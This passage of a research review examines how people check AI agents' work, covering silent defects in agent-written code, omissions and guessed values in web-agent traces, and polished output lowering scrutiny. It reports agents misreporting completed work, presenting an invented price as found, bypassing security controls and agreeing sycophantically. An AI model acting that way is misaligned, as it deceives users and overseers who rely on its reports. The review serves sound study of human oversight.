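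To test comprehension, the researchers asked students to sketch how the relevant parts of the shop fit together and to judge statements about the details. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI group averaged 0.59 and the group without AI averaged 0.62. All the students then tried to add a login function without help. This task resembled the first, so students who had understood the first should have had an advantage. But only three succeeded, one from the AI group and two from the other, which is too few to compare the groups.

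Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the similar averages hide large differences between people. From the recordings, chat logs and test results, they sorted the students into three types. "Self-sufficient" developers can understand the system, plan the change and carry it out alone. "Understanding-gated" developers understand the system and plan the change themselves but may need AI to write the code. "AI-steered" developers let the AI lead throughout. Average comprehension was 0.73 for the three self-sufficient students, 0.76 for the ten understanding-gated ones and 0.36 for the eight AI-steered ones.

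But these scores are partly circular, because the researchers used the comprehension results to sort students into types. A student with a poor sketch was more likely to count as AI-steered. Three of the eight AI-steered students were in the group without AI, so AI can't have lowered their scores in that session. They may have learned less because they had relied on AI for years, or they may have been weaker programmers who would have struggled anyway.

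Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT finished the registration feature, but none of them could then add the login. So a person can complete a realistic change to an unfamiliar system without learning enough to make a similar one alone. This conclusion doesn't depend much on how the researchers defined the types of student.

### Small samples or different tasks

The samples are small enough to explain much of the disagreement. Neither experiment on inherited code shows that understanding was unharmed. In both, the average score was three or four percentage points lower with AI. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads that Alakmeh and colleagues report gives a 95% interval from about 25 points lower with AI to about 20 points higher. A loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found is well within that range. With only 15 students, Qiao and colleagues could also have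 missed a loss of a point or two out of 15.

But the tasks probably matter as well. People who write a program from scratch by hand know the code because they wrote it, and those who use AI partly lose that advantage. Nobody has it with inherited code. Qiao and colleagues asked largely about parts of the application that existed before the students arrived, and reading those parts is useful with or without Copilot. In the online shop, everyone also had written instructions naming the main files involved. The loss of understanding should therefore be smaller on such questions than on questions about code that people would otherwise have written themselves.

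AI may also help people reach parts of a project they would never have reached alone. Without Copilot, students passed about as many tests as the first of the three parts had, so many of them probably never got far with the code that saves data. Students got further with Copilot, and may have learned a little about more of the application even if they learned less about each part.

Students in an earlier study of ten people described both effects (Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025, *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*). One found it easier to see where to edit with Copilot. Another thought that people who don't understand the code might be better off without Copilot, because "you're thinking more about what needs to go where".

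If this explanation is right, AI users should do about as well as others on questions about the inherited code and worse on questions about the feature they added. An experiment to test this would need both kinds of question about the same project, a random order of conditions, and far more than 15 or 21 people.

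## Defects in agent-written code that passes its checks

Participants in Oertel, Klünder and Hebig's study knew that the code they were searching contained faults, but people who review an agent's code usually don't have that warning.

Records of real work can't show how often people miss such defects. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the agent's work departed from what the developer wanted. But they counted an episode only if the developer objected in the chat, so defects that nobody noticed aren't in the data. Researchers have to know where the defects are to measure what people miss, so Dissanayake and colleagues planted them in their experiment.

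### Correct, silently wrong and visibly wrong

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent had to write one function inside a partly written program. Participants could read all the requirements in a brief, edit the code, run it with their own inputs and ask the agent questions. They had to use the agent, and they couldn't move on until the code passed a set of automatic checks. They were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

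The researchers controlled the agent's first answer in each of the six tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained a defect but passed the checks, and in two it failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had done, and then did another of each kind. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

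### A refund that disappears

In the billing task, the function calculates each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. A refund should reduce the total, while a cancelled charge should leave it unchanged. The defective code ignored refunds as well as cancelled charges.

If a member has an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the total should be zero, but the defective code returns $40. If the member has an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25, both the correct and the defective code return $40. So a participant could test cancellations, get the right answer and learn nothing about refunds. The automatic checks passed because none of them required the code to subtract a refund.

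| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.14 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.11 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.40 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.92 |
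| Attendance | Drops members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.30 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.67 |

Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. (One other task had no recorded outcome.) The rate ranged from 8% for conflicts to 75% for billing. Anyone told to handle refunds has an obvious reason to try one, but fewer people would probably think to try scheduling one class to end at ten o'clock and another to start then. The average therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

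The resolution rate also rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Participants saw their results between rounds, and one who learned of a failed solution suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice may have helped too. Ordinary users seldom get a prompt report on the defects they missed, so the first round probably better reflects how they check. The reported rates don't include false alarms, and people who suspect a trap may start rejecting correct code.

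Defects are rarer in real work than in the single-function tasks, and often of a different kind. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agents completed about 95% of requests given one at a time. People who meet a defect in one request out of twenty may check less carefully than these participants, who met one in most tasks. When the agents received 20 requests in a row on the same project, the most common failure for nine of the ten was breaking something unrelated to the request. The single-function tasks couldn't include this kind of defect, and a user who tries only the new feature won't find it.

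### Confidence in undetected errors

People who missed a silent defect were usually confident that the code was right. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 missed defects (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when participants missed the defect and 4.30 when they resolved it. In the second round, the averages were 3.94 and 4.22. Seeing their first results barely lowered participants' confidence on later silent defects, even though they resolved more of them.

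People who had missed the defect were almost as confident as those who had resolved it, so confidence was nearly useless for telling sound work from faulty work. Those who had resolved it were rating repaired code, so their confidence was mostly justified. The ratings don't measure exactly how overconfident people were, because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a claim to be right 80% of the time.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found that 86 Python programmers often failed to notice when assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 were wrong. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if some statement about the program is false, such as "the returned list contains no duplicates". Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with one assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. They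 recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

This matters for anyone who relies on tests that an agent wrote, because tests are made of assertions. Judging the tests may be no easier than judging the code. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. People were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident with poor explanations (4.25) than with none (3.99).

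### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues went through participants' messages, test runs and edits to see how far each person got with each silent defect.

| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the mandatory checks | 6 |
| Made generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced output that showed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
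| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a test aimed at the requirements | 26 |
| Fixed the defect another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

Participants went beyond the mandatory checks in all but six tasks, but the hard part was usually thinking of the right test. In 29 of the 43 misses, they never tested a specific requirement. Asking the agent to "check" the billing code or rerunning the example from the brief would not necessarily have exposed the missing refund. When participants produced output that showed a defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases.

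Interviews after the experiment suggest why. One participant assumed the solution was correct because the test cases and mandatory checks had passed. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, and a third had the agent write the tests. A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example didn't include the same word with different capitalization, tested this separately and saw the code fail. Someone else thought the tasks were too low-stakes to be worth more effort. That may have been sensible in a laboratory, and some of these participants might check more carefully at work.

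In five cases, participants' output showed the defect but they didn't recognise it. This could happen when, for example, someone enters a $40 charge and a $40 refund without first working out that the answer should be zero. They may then see "$40" and find it reasonable. Participants seem to have become better at recognising defects shown in their output, doing so in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They also aimed checks at specific requirements in more tasks (63%, up from 50%), but that increase could easily be chance.

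The categories are approximate. A participant who read the code carefully but silently might appear in the logs to have done very little. Two researchers independently labeled a sample of the data and agreed on 75% of it.

### Asking an agent to check the work

Participants who asked the agent to check its own code were relying on something even current agents do badly. Cuadron and Gupta had their ten agents review finished code, half of which was wrong, without telling them who had written it. The agents judged the code correctly 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, accepted less of the wrong code but also rejected about half of the correct code.

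An agent's own tests aren't much better evidence. *FeatureArc* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents extend software in stages, compares attempts at the same stage of the same task. Code that passed the agent's own final tests passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for code that failed the agent's tests.

But agents can make good use of outside feedback. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that their work had failed verification, the agents repaired between a third and a half of their mistakes in one attempt. They repaired more when told which test had failed. So a user who notices that a total is wrong but can't find the cause may still be able to get it fixed by describing what they saw.

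### After a visible failure

People have much less trouble when a check fails. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures. Beginners can also make use of failed checks. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted small bugs in AI-written code for 917 students on an introductory programming course. Failing tests revealed the bugs, and students fixed them on the next attempt more often than they fixed failures that came from their own prompts.

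On average, participants were no more careful after a visible failure. They resolved 38.9% of the silent defects that came before it in the same round and 40% of those that came after. Timing seemed to matter, though. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect was in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that failure makes people alert for a short time and that a single success may undo this, much like automation complacency.

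*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) provides a loose parallel. People watched videos of a robot and bet on whether it would succeed. Of the 145 who saw it fail, 3% gave its past successes as their reason for betting on it right after the failure, and 62% did after two more successes. But the study measured trust in a robot, not how carefully anyone checked its work.

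The 9.1% figure is weak evidence because it rests on 11 tasks by six people, and the paper calls the result suggestive. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since 12 and 1 make 13 successes after a visible failure, but 40% of 35 tasks is 14. If the missing success was among the 11 tasks, the figure doubles to 18%.

The results for individual tasks raise another doubt. The paper's counts imply that equipment and waitlist always came third in their rounds, so all 11 tasks would have been one of these two. The totals imply that people who reached equipment or waitlist straight after a visible failure resolved seven or eight of 12, which fits the idea of a brief period of alertness. But the same calculation for billing and attendance, the second tasks, gives the opposite result. People who had just seen a visible failure resolved five of 12, while people who had just finished a correct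 task, with no visible failure yet in that round, resolved seven of 12. If failure reliably made people alert and success made them careless, the first group should have done better. The six people with the very low score may just have been worse at checking.

### Who caught the defects

Participants who rated themselves as better programmers resolved more silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the overall trend is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.041). In Balepur and colleagues' website experiment, students with an agent built good games whatever their background, but background mattered again here, where the agent's code looked finished and wasn't right.

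Participants who often delegated tasks to AI resolved no more defects than those who rarely did. With 36 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from experience, but it makes sense that experience would help little. Someone can use an agent every day without learning which defects they missed, because a silent defect gives no feedback.

The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they all "looked legit". Such a review can make a developer confident, but it is thorough only if they can recognize a wrong line. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), which used an older model, GPT-4o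 mini, similarly found that expert programmers could often tell when its answers were wrong, while novices were at serious risk of being misled.

Knowing the particular code may matter more than general skill in catching defects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, a large project with human-written code. Reviewers who had reviewed the same file before were more likely to catch the defect, but those with more reviewing experience overall were not. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with agent-written code didn't test how well participants understood the code, so it can't show whether better comprehension led to more catches.

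### Whether slower checking works better

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, because the clock ran until they moved on to the next task. Someone who spotted the missing refund after three minutes still had to fix it or ask for a fix, rerun the checks and test refunds again. The difference therefore doesn't show that people should check for longer.

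Participants may well have spent some of the extra five minutes looking for the defect. In *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021), a survey of 102 programmers, finding a fault generally took longer than fixing it. Participants who caught defects also spent a larger share of their time without typing (62%, compared with 43%), which might mean that they were reading and thinking, or that they were waiting for the agent to make a correction. Time on a task still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the round and the order of the tasks, but this adjustment doesn't remove the repair time.

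The participants' ratings of their own thoroughness have a similar problem. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. They may have been more thorough on that task, but they gave the rating afterwards, so finding and fixing the defect could also have made them feel more thorough.

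Eye tracking could separate the time people spend looking at code from the time they spend repairing it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs. But people may look longer at a line because they already suspect it, so this doesn't show that looking longer helps them find bugs. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes, but general patterns of eye movement didn't reliably distinguish defects people caught from those they missed. A simpler test would be to record how long people took to notice the defect and compare that with how long the others checked before giving up.

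The differences between tasks show that time alone isn't enough to find a defect. Participants averaged 8.67 minutes on the conflicts task, and only one of 12 resolved the defect. Even if the one who succeeded took 20 minutes, the other 11 averaged more than seven and a half. On the billing task, nine of 12 succeeded, and the average was 6.14 minutes, including repairs. Participants needed to try two back-to-back classes to see the conflicts defect, and spending longer on other tests would not have revealed it.

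## Missing items and guessed values in an agent's web tasks

Someone who doubted the conflicts code could test it on two back-to-back classes. A person who sends an agent to the web usually gets back a price, a name or a list, which they can check only against the pages it came from or against what they asked for.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people do this, with 12 participants each. All worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which browses websites and runs code. Its trace shows the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and regular screenshots.

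### A price the agent could not find

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to run at the same time. One was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets, if they went four times a year. Participants could step in or try again as they liked.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, in six runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got to the right answer.

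The agent uses an estimated price in its calculation like any other number. If the estimate is $5 too low, the saving comes out $20 too low for each child who needs that ticket, and the total still looks plausible. Four participants concentrated on the final result when reviewing, and another four checked further only if something in it looked unlikely or wrong, so a plausible total gave them no reason to look. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

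The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which the question left open. Residents have to tick a box on the aquarium's website to see their prices. Only two participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent had prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. Its assumption seems to have depended on the website's layout rather than anything about the family.

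The guessed price and the assumption about residence are both silent defects, like the missing refund in the billing code.

### Recipes that never reached the file

Another task was to find all the tuna appetizers on a cooking website and save their names and web addresses in an alphabetized file. Of ten completed attempts, one was correct, four were acceptable and five were wrong. In most of the wrong ones, the agent had the heading of the appetizer section in view but never scrolled down to the recipes.

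If the file lists four recipes and leaves out two, the user can open each link, confirm that the dish contains tuna and is an appetizer, and check the alphabetical order. The file passes all of these checks, but none of them can reveal the two missing recipes. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which proposes an automatic way to find omissions in summaries, describes the same difficulty when it says that an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify".

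*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) gives the example of a search engine that extracted answers from a web page and left out the context needed to interpret them. The results gave no sign that text was missing. To catch the problem, a searcher would have had to be curious enough to open the source and then notice that the missing text changed the meaning.

The recipe user would have to go back to the request, work out what "all" requires, and check which pages list appetizers and whether the agent read them to the end. This is harder after an interruption, and most participants wanted to do other things while the agent worked. One said that if they didn't check immediately, "it's hard for me to go back."

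The trace holds some of the answers, but nine of the 12 complained that its text, screenshots or plans were verbose, repetitive or confusing. The problem extends beyond technology workers and this agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people who were new to agents as they used two commercial ones, and found that overwhelming communication was one of the main barriers.

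A trace can also be wrong. In the remaining task, ordering a pizza, one participant asked for extra items and read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In this case, the user could have found the error by opening the cart and counting the items. Only one of nine completed pizza orders was wrong.

### Turning an absence into a question

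With a list of requirements, a reviewer can replace "Is anything missing?" with questions that show where to look, such as "Did the agent read the appetizer section to the end?" and "Does the file contain as many tuna recipes as that section?" For the aquarium, the reviewer could ask whether the youth price came from the aquarium's own price list. A reviewer who then looks for a screenshot with that price and can't find one has noticed that something is missing.

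The second study tested a display based on this idea. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers using three displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short written justification with citations that linked to the relevant screenshots. The third had a checklist of requirements, with ticks for those the agent had met, and a list of assumptions. The assumptions were decisions that affected the answer but were hard to foresee, such as assuming that a family with museum passes would bring no guests. Participants could also see the full trace at any time.

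| Display | Wrong answers recognized | Correct answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23, so each display is only three judgments ahead of the one above it. Each display also had its own three questions, so the tasks weren't balanced across displays. One wrong answer in the requirements display was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York offered classes before 7 a.m. Many people would doubt that immediately. One wrong answer in the flowchart display was a link to the wrong database of dog genome files, which few people could recognize as wrong.

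For some questions, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also accepted "insufficient information" as correct. This doesn't explain the result for requirements, since the rule covered both wrong answers in the citation display and only one in each of the others. People spent longest with the requirements display and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for citations. They may have found more errors partly because they had to look longer and harder.

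Still, one participant preferred this display because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find", while the other two displays suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any."

### A sensible plan, badly carried out

Six of the 12 participants said at least once that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

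The aquarium question shows why this is weak evidence. A sensible person would find the day prices, multiply by four visits, find the price of the passes, and subtract. An agent that invents the youth price in the first step still follows this plan, so a summary of its steps would look the same as if it had found the price. Bainbridge's plant operators were in a similar position when they could only judge whether a computer's decision seemed acceptable.

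Looking at the process does help when a whole step is missing. One task was to find Yellowstone hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant looked for a step where the agent read the reviews to check whether the reviewers had children, and correctly rejected the answer because there wasn't one.

Evidence on the screen can mislead reviewers in a similar way. One participant thought another wrong answer was right because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." Reviewers won't notice that evidence is missing for a requirement they haven't thought of.

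### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the final study, the researchers put the requirements and assumptions alongside the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether it had, and a red X meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. This time, the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays. Half of the answers were wrong. For example, one named only a single Apple director when three fitted the question, and another put the saving from a set of museum passes at $195 instead of $265.

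Participants correctly judged 37 of 48 answers (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the ordinary trace. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. More worryingly, participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 with the ordinary trace. Those who caught an error with the new display averaged 4.23, so people who had just accepted a wrong answer felt at least as sure as people who had rejected one. These averages come from 11 misses and 13 catches, so their exact size means little, but they fit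 what Dissanayake and colleagues found with code.

The green ticks may have contributed to the problem. The researchers made the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported it as met. A reviewer can easily assume that someone checked the ticked items, when the ticks only repeat the agent's report. Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant had to trust that the agent's search was complete, because "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

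These results probably overstate how well people check an agent's answers in ordinary use. Participants knew they had to judge the answer, and many used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when the stakes were low. Doing the task themselves may also have hidden a difference between the displays. On the other hand, the answers came from GPT-5 and, in the second study, GPT-4o, and a current agent might find more of the prices and scroll down more often.

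None of the three studies tested a list that users wrote before seeing the answer. Such a list wouldn't contain the agent's claims about its own work, but it would still lack anything the user forgot.

### When a missing item is a matter of judgment

One participant in the first study noticed that the file held only five of the six relevant tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough." An evaluator would still mark the missing recipe as an omission. But this participant accepted it knowingly, unlike a user who believes the file is complete when the agent never scrolled down.

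People also changed their criteria during the tasks. Five added items to their pizza order after seeing the menu. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Several answers for the family's saving are therefore defensible. The researchers counted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so even the count of ten wrong answers out of 12 reflects lenient scoring.

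This limits the usefulness of a list of requirements written in advance. A parent may not think to specify weekends until they see that weekend prices differ. A list of assumptions can help because it lets people object to a choice they would never have thought to mention. In the final study, three participants disagreed with assumptions shown in the display. The agent could also ask before making each choice. Participants liked such questions, but the researchers expect that asking about every choice would be too burdensome.

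### Failures that users expect to notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted Reddit complaints about AI agents into 23 types of failure. Then 73 experienced users each read scenarios for five of the types and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each type.

Users generally considered a type of problem more serious if they expected it to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Examples include an agent bypassing a security control or misreporting what it has done. One Reddit user described an agent that failed to update one of 15 files but reported that it had. Participants considered it much less serious when an agent handed back unfinished work, rating this 2.35 out of 5. That may be because users can often see that the work is unfinished, whereas a false report hides it.

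Flattery and excessive agreement appear in replies that users already read. Of the 17 people who rated each type of failure, 15 said they had experienced an agent agreeing with them against the evidence, and only five said they had experienced one bypassing a security control. The second number may leave out cases that nobody noticed. Unnoticed cases also affect the ratings of how easy failures are to notice. Participants who said they had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than those who only found it plausible, but anyone who had experienced it without noticing would be in the wrong group.

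The study therefore measured what users expect to notice, not whether they would notice it. Their memories were also incomplete. When asked for an example before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific failure. None of the 73 mentioned flattery or excessive apology, though it was familiar to 81% of the people who later rated it.

### Omissions in clinical notes and summaries

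Some medical studies count omissions separately from other errors. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations (statements that the patient's record doesn't support). In another evaluation, 47% of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4 had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports that a breast surgery team tried an AI assistant on 62 patient charts. The team gave 84% of the summaries high scores for accuracy but scored 45% negatively on whether they covered the pertinent information thoroughly.

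Clinicians can evidently find omissions when asked to evaluate a summary. However, these counts include only the omissions they found and don't cover routine work. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI note-taking tools, points out that studies of the tools in use have focused on documentation time and workload, not on whether clinicians catch the errors.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. This counts against the idea that people always find omissions harder to catch than wrong statements. Physicians may do relatively well on omissions because they already know what a message to a patient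 should contain, while someone collecting tuna recipes doesn't know how many there are. But the physicians still missed most errors of both kinds, so having a wrong statement on the page to inspect didn't help them much.

Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI output, tested AI judges, which are language models that check other models' work. The experiment provides no direct evidence about human reviewers. The judges compared consultation transcripts with notes, some of which lacked a fact or contained an added or altered one. Eight versions of the judge scored notes with added or altered facts below the correct versions 79% to 94% of the time. For notes with a missing fact, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

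Asking the judges to look for missing information did not solve the problem. Detection improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but most of the incomplete notes still passed. One version of this procedure flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the complete notes. Another flagged 37% and 6%, respectively.

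## How polish and length affect what readers check

A clinical note with a missing fact can read as smoothly as a complete one. The same is true of a report, web page or spreadsheet from an agent, and people may check it less carefully because it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) offers some evidence from ordinary use. It compares conversations in which Claude made something with conversations in which it only answered.

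### Finished work and fewer questions

Anthropic analysed 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, held on its chat website, Claude.ai, during one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them (12.3%), Claude produced an "artifact", Anthropic's word for outputs such as apps, documents, interactive tools and code. Claude.ai is mainly a chat assistant, but someone who receives a working app from it is in much the same position as someone who had an agent build one.

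A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each conversation and recorded which of 11 behaviours the user showed. The table gives seven of the 11.

| What the user did | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for revisions or built on earlier replies | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Clarified the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Gave examples of what they wanted | 52.9% | 39.5% |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
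| Noticed that Claude might lack context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Users who received an artifact gave more instructions but did less visible checking. Fact-checking had the largest relative drop, about 40%. With this many conversations, chance is unlikely to explain the differences. But visible fact-checking was rare with or without an artifact, and more than 90% of the conversations without one had none.

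The result is more surprising because users with artifacts revised more often. Across the whole sample, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations where they revised the work and only 3.2% of those where they didn't. Nearly everyone with an artifact revised it, so by a rough calculation about 17% of them should have questioned the reasoning, but only 13% did. Perhaps revising an artifact differs from revising other work, since someone can ask Claude to move a button on a web page without considering whether the prices on it are right.

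### What the chat logs leave out

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished. It also suggests that they may be making things for which facts matter less than appearance or function, or checking the work outside the chat.

Checks outside the chat are a serious problem for the comparison, because people can often test an artifact by using it. If the owner of the booking site tries a cancellation, finds that the site uses the wrong clock, and asks Claude to correct it, the log contains the request but not the test. Someone who asked Claude for the date of a treaty has nothing to run, so they may be more likely to question the answer in the chat.

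The clearer instructions could also explain part of the result. People who tell Claude exactly what they want leave out less context, so they have fewer gaps to point out later.

Anthropic found similar rates on different days of the week and in six languages, so an unusual day is less likely to have produced the results. But a model that misclassified conversations about artifacts could make the same mistakes every day. The sample also probably includes many early adopters. A preliminary look at Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found consistent patterns, but Anthropic says more research is needed because Claude Code has different users and functions.

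The Index shows that people write less about correctness when they receive an artifact, but it can't establish that the artifact's appearance is the reason.

### Why easy reading can feel like truth

Appearance could matter because of processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. Wänke and Hansen (2015) write in *Relative Processing Fluency* that this feeling of ease affects many kinds of judgment, including whether a statement seems true.

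In an early study of repetition, *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), people rated 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics and sports in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and people grew more certain that these were true, even when they were false.

Repetition makes a statement easier to read, but people may also remember having seen the statement and take that as support. To isolate the effect of ease of reading, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, changed only the colour of the text. They showed 229 students 32 statements that a city was in a certain country, some in blue or red, which stood out well against the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the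 easily read statements true slightly more often than chance, and the others at chance level.

However, in two online studies for *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. The effect of colour contrast on belief may be less robust than researchers had thought, according to a meta-analysis combining these studies with published ones. There is much better evidence that repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it. Polish in an agent's report differs from both contrast and repetition, because grammar, headings and charts could affect readers in ways besides making the report easy to read.

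People may take easily processed statements to be true because such statements often are. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Christian Unkelbach proposed that people learn this link from experience. He then gave participants a learning phase in which easily processed statements tended to be false, and afterward they tended to judge such statements false.

Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, also changed what repetition meant to people. Students judged neutral false statements true 72% of the time if they had seen them earlier in the session and 39% of the time if they hadn't. Another group, told that everything in the first part had been false, judged the repeated statements true 19% of the time and the new ones 61% of the time. This group could reject whatever they remembered, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of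 the feeling of ease. But it shows that people can reverse how they use a cue once they know what it means.

People who use agents rarely get such clear instructions, and silent defects seldom teach them that polished work can be wrong.

### When polish stops being evidence

A cue can also lose its value when the source of the work changes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a manager receives 1,000 reports written by people, of which 700 are sound and 300 contain a serious fault. Writers who are careful about facts tend to be careful about presentation too, so 80% of the sound reports are polished, compared with 40% of the faulty ones. The manager then receives 1,000 reports from an AI system. Again 700 are sound, but the system polishes 98% of the sound reports and 95% of the faulty ones.

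| | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and sound | 560 | 686 |
| Polished and faulty | 120 | 285 |
| Unpolished and sound | 140 | 14 |
| Unpolished and faulty | 180 | 15 |
| Share of polished reports that are sound | 82% | 71% |

Before looking at a report, the manager should be 70% confident that it is sound. Polish should raise that confidence to about 82% if a person wrote the report, but should barely change it if an AI did.

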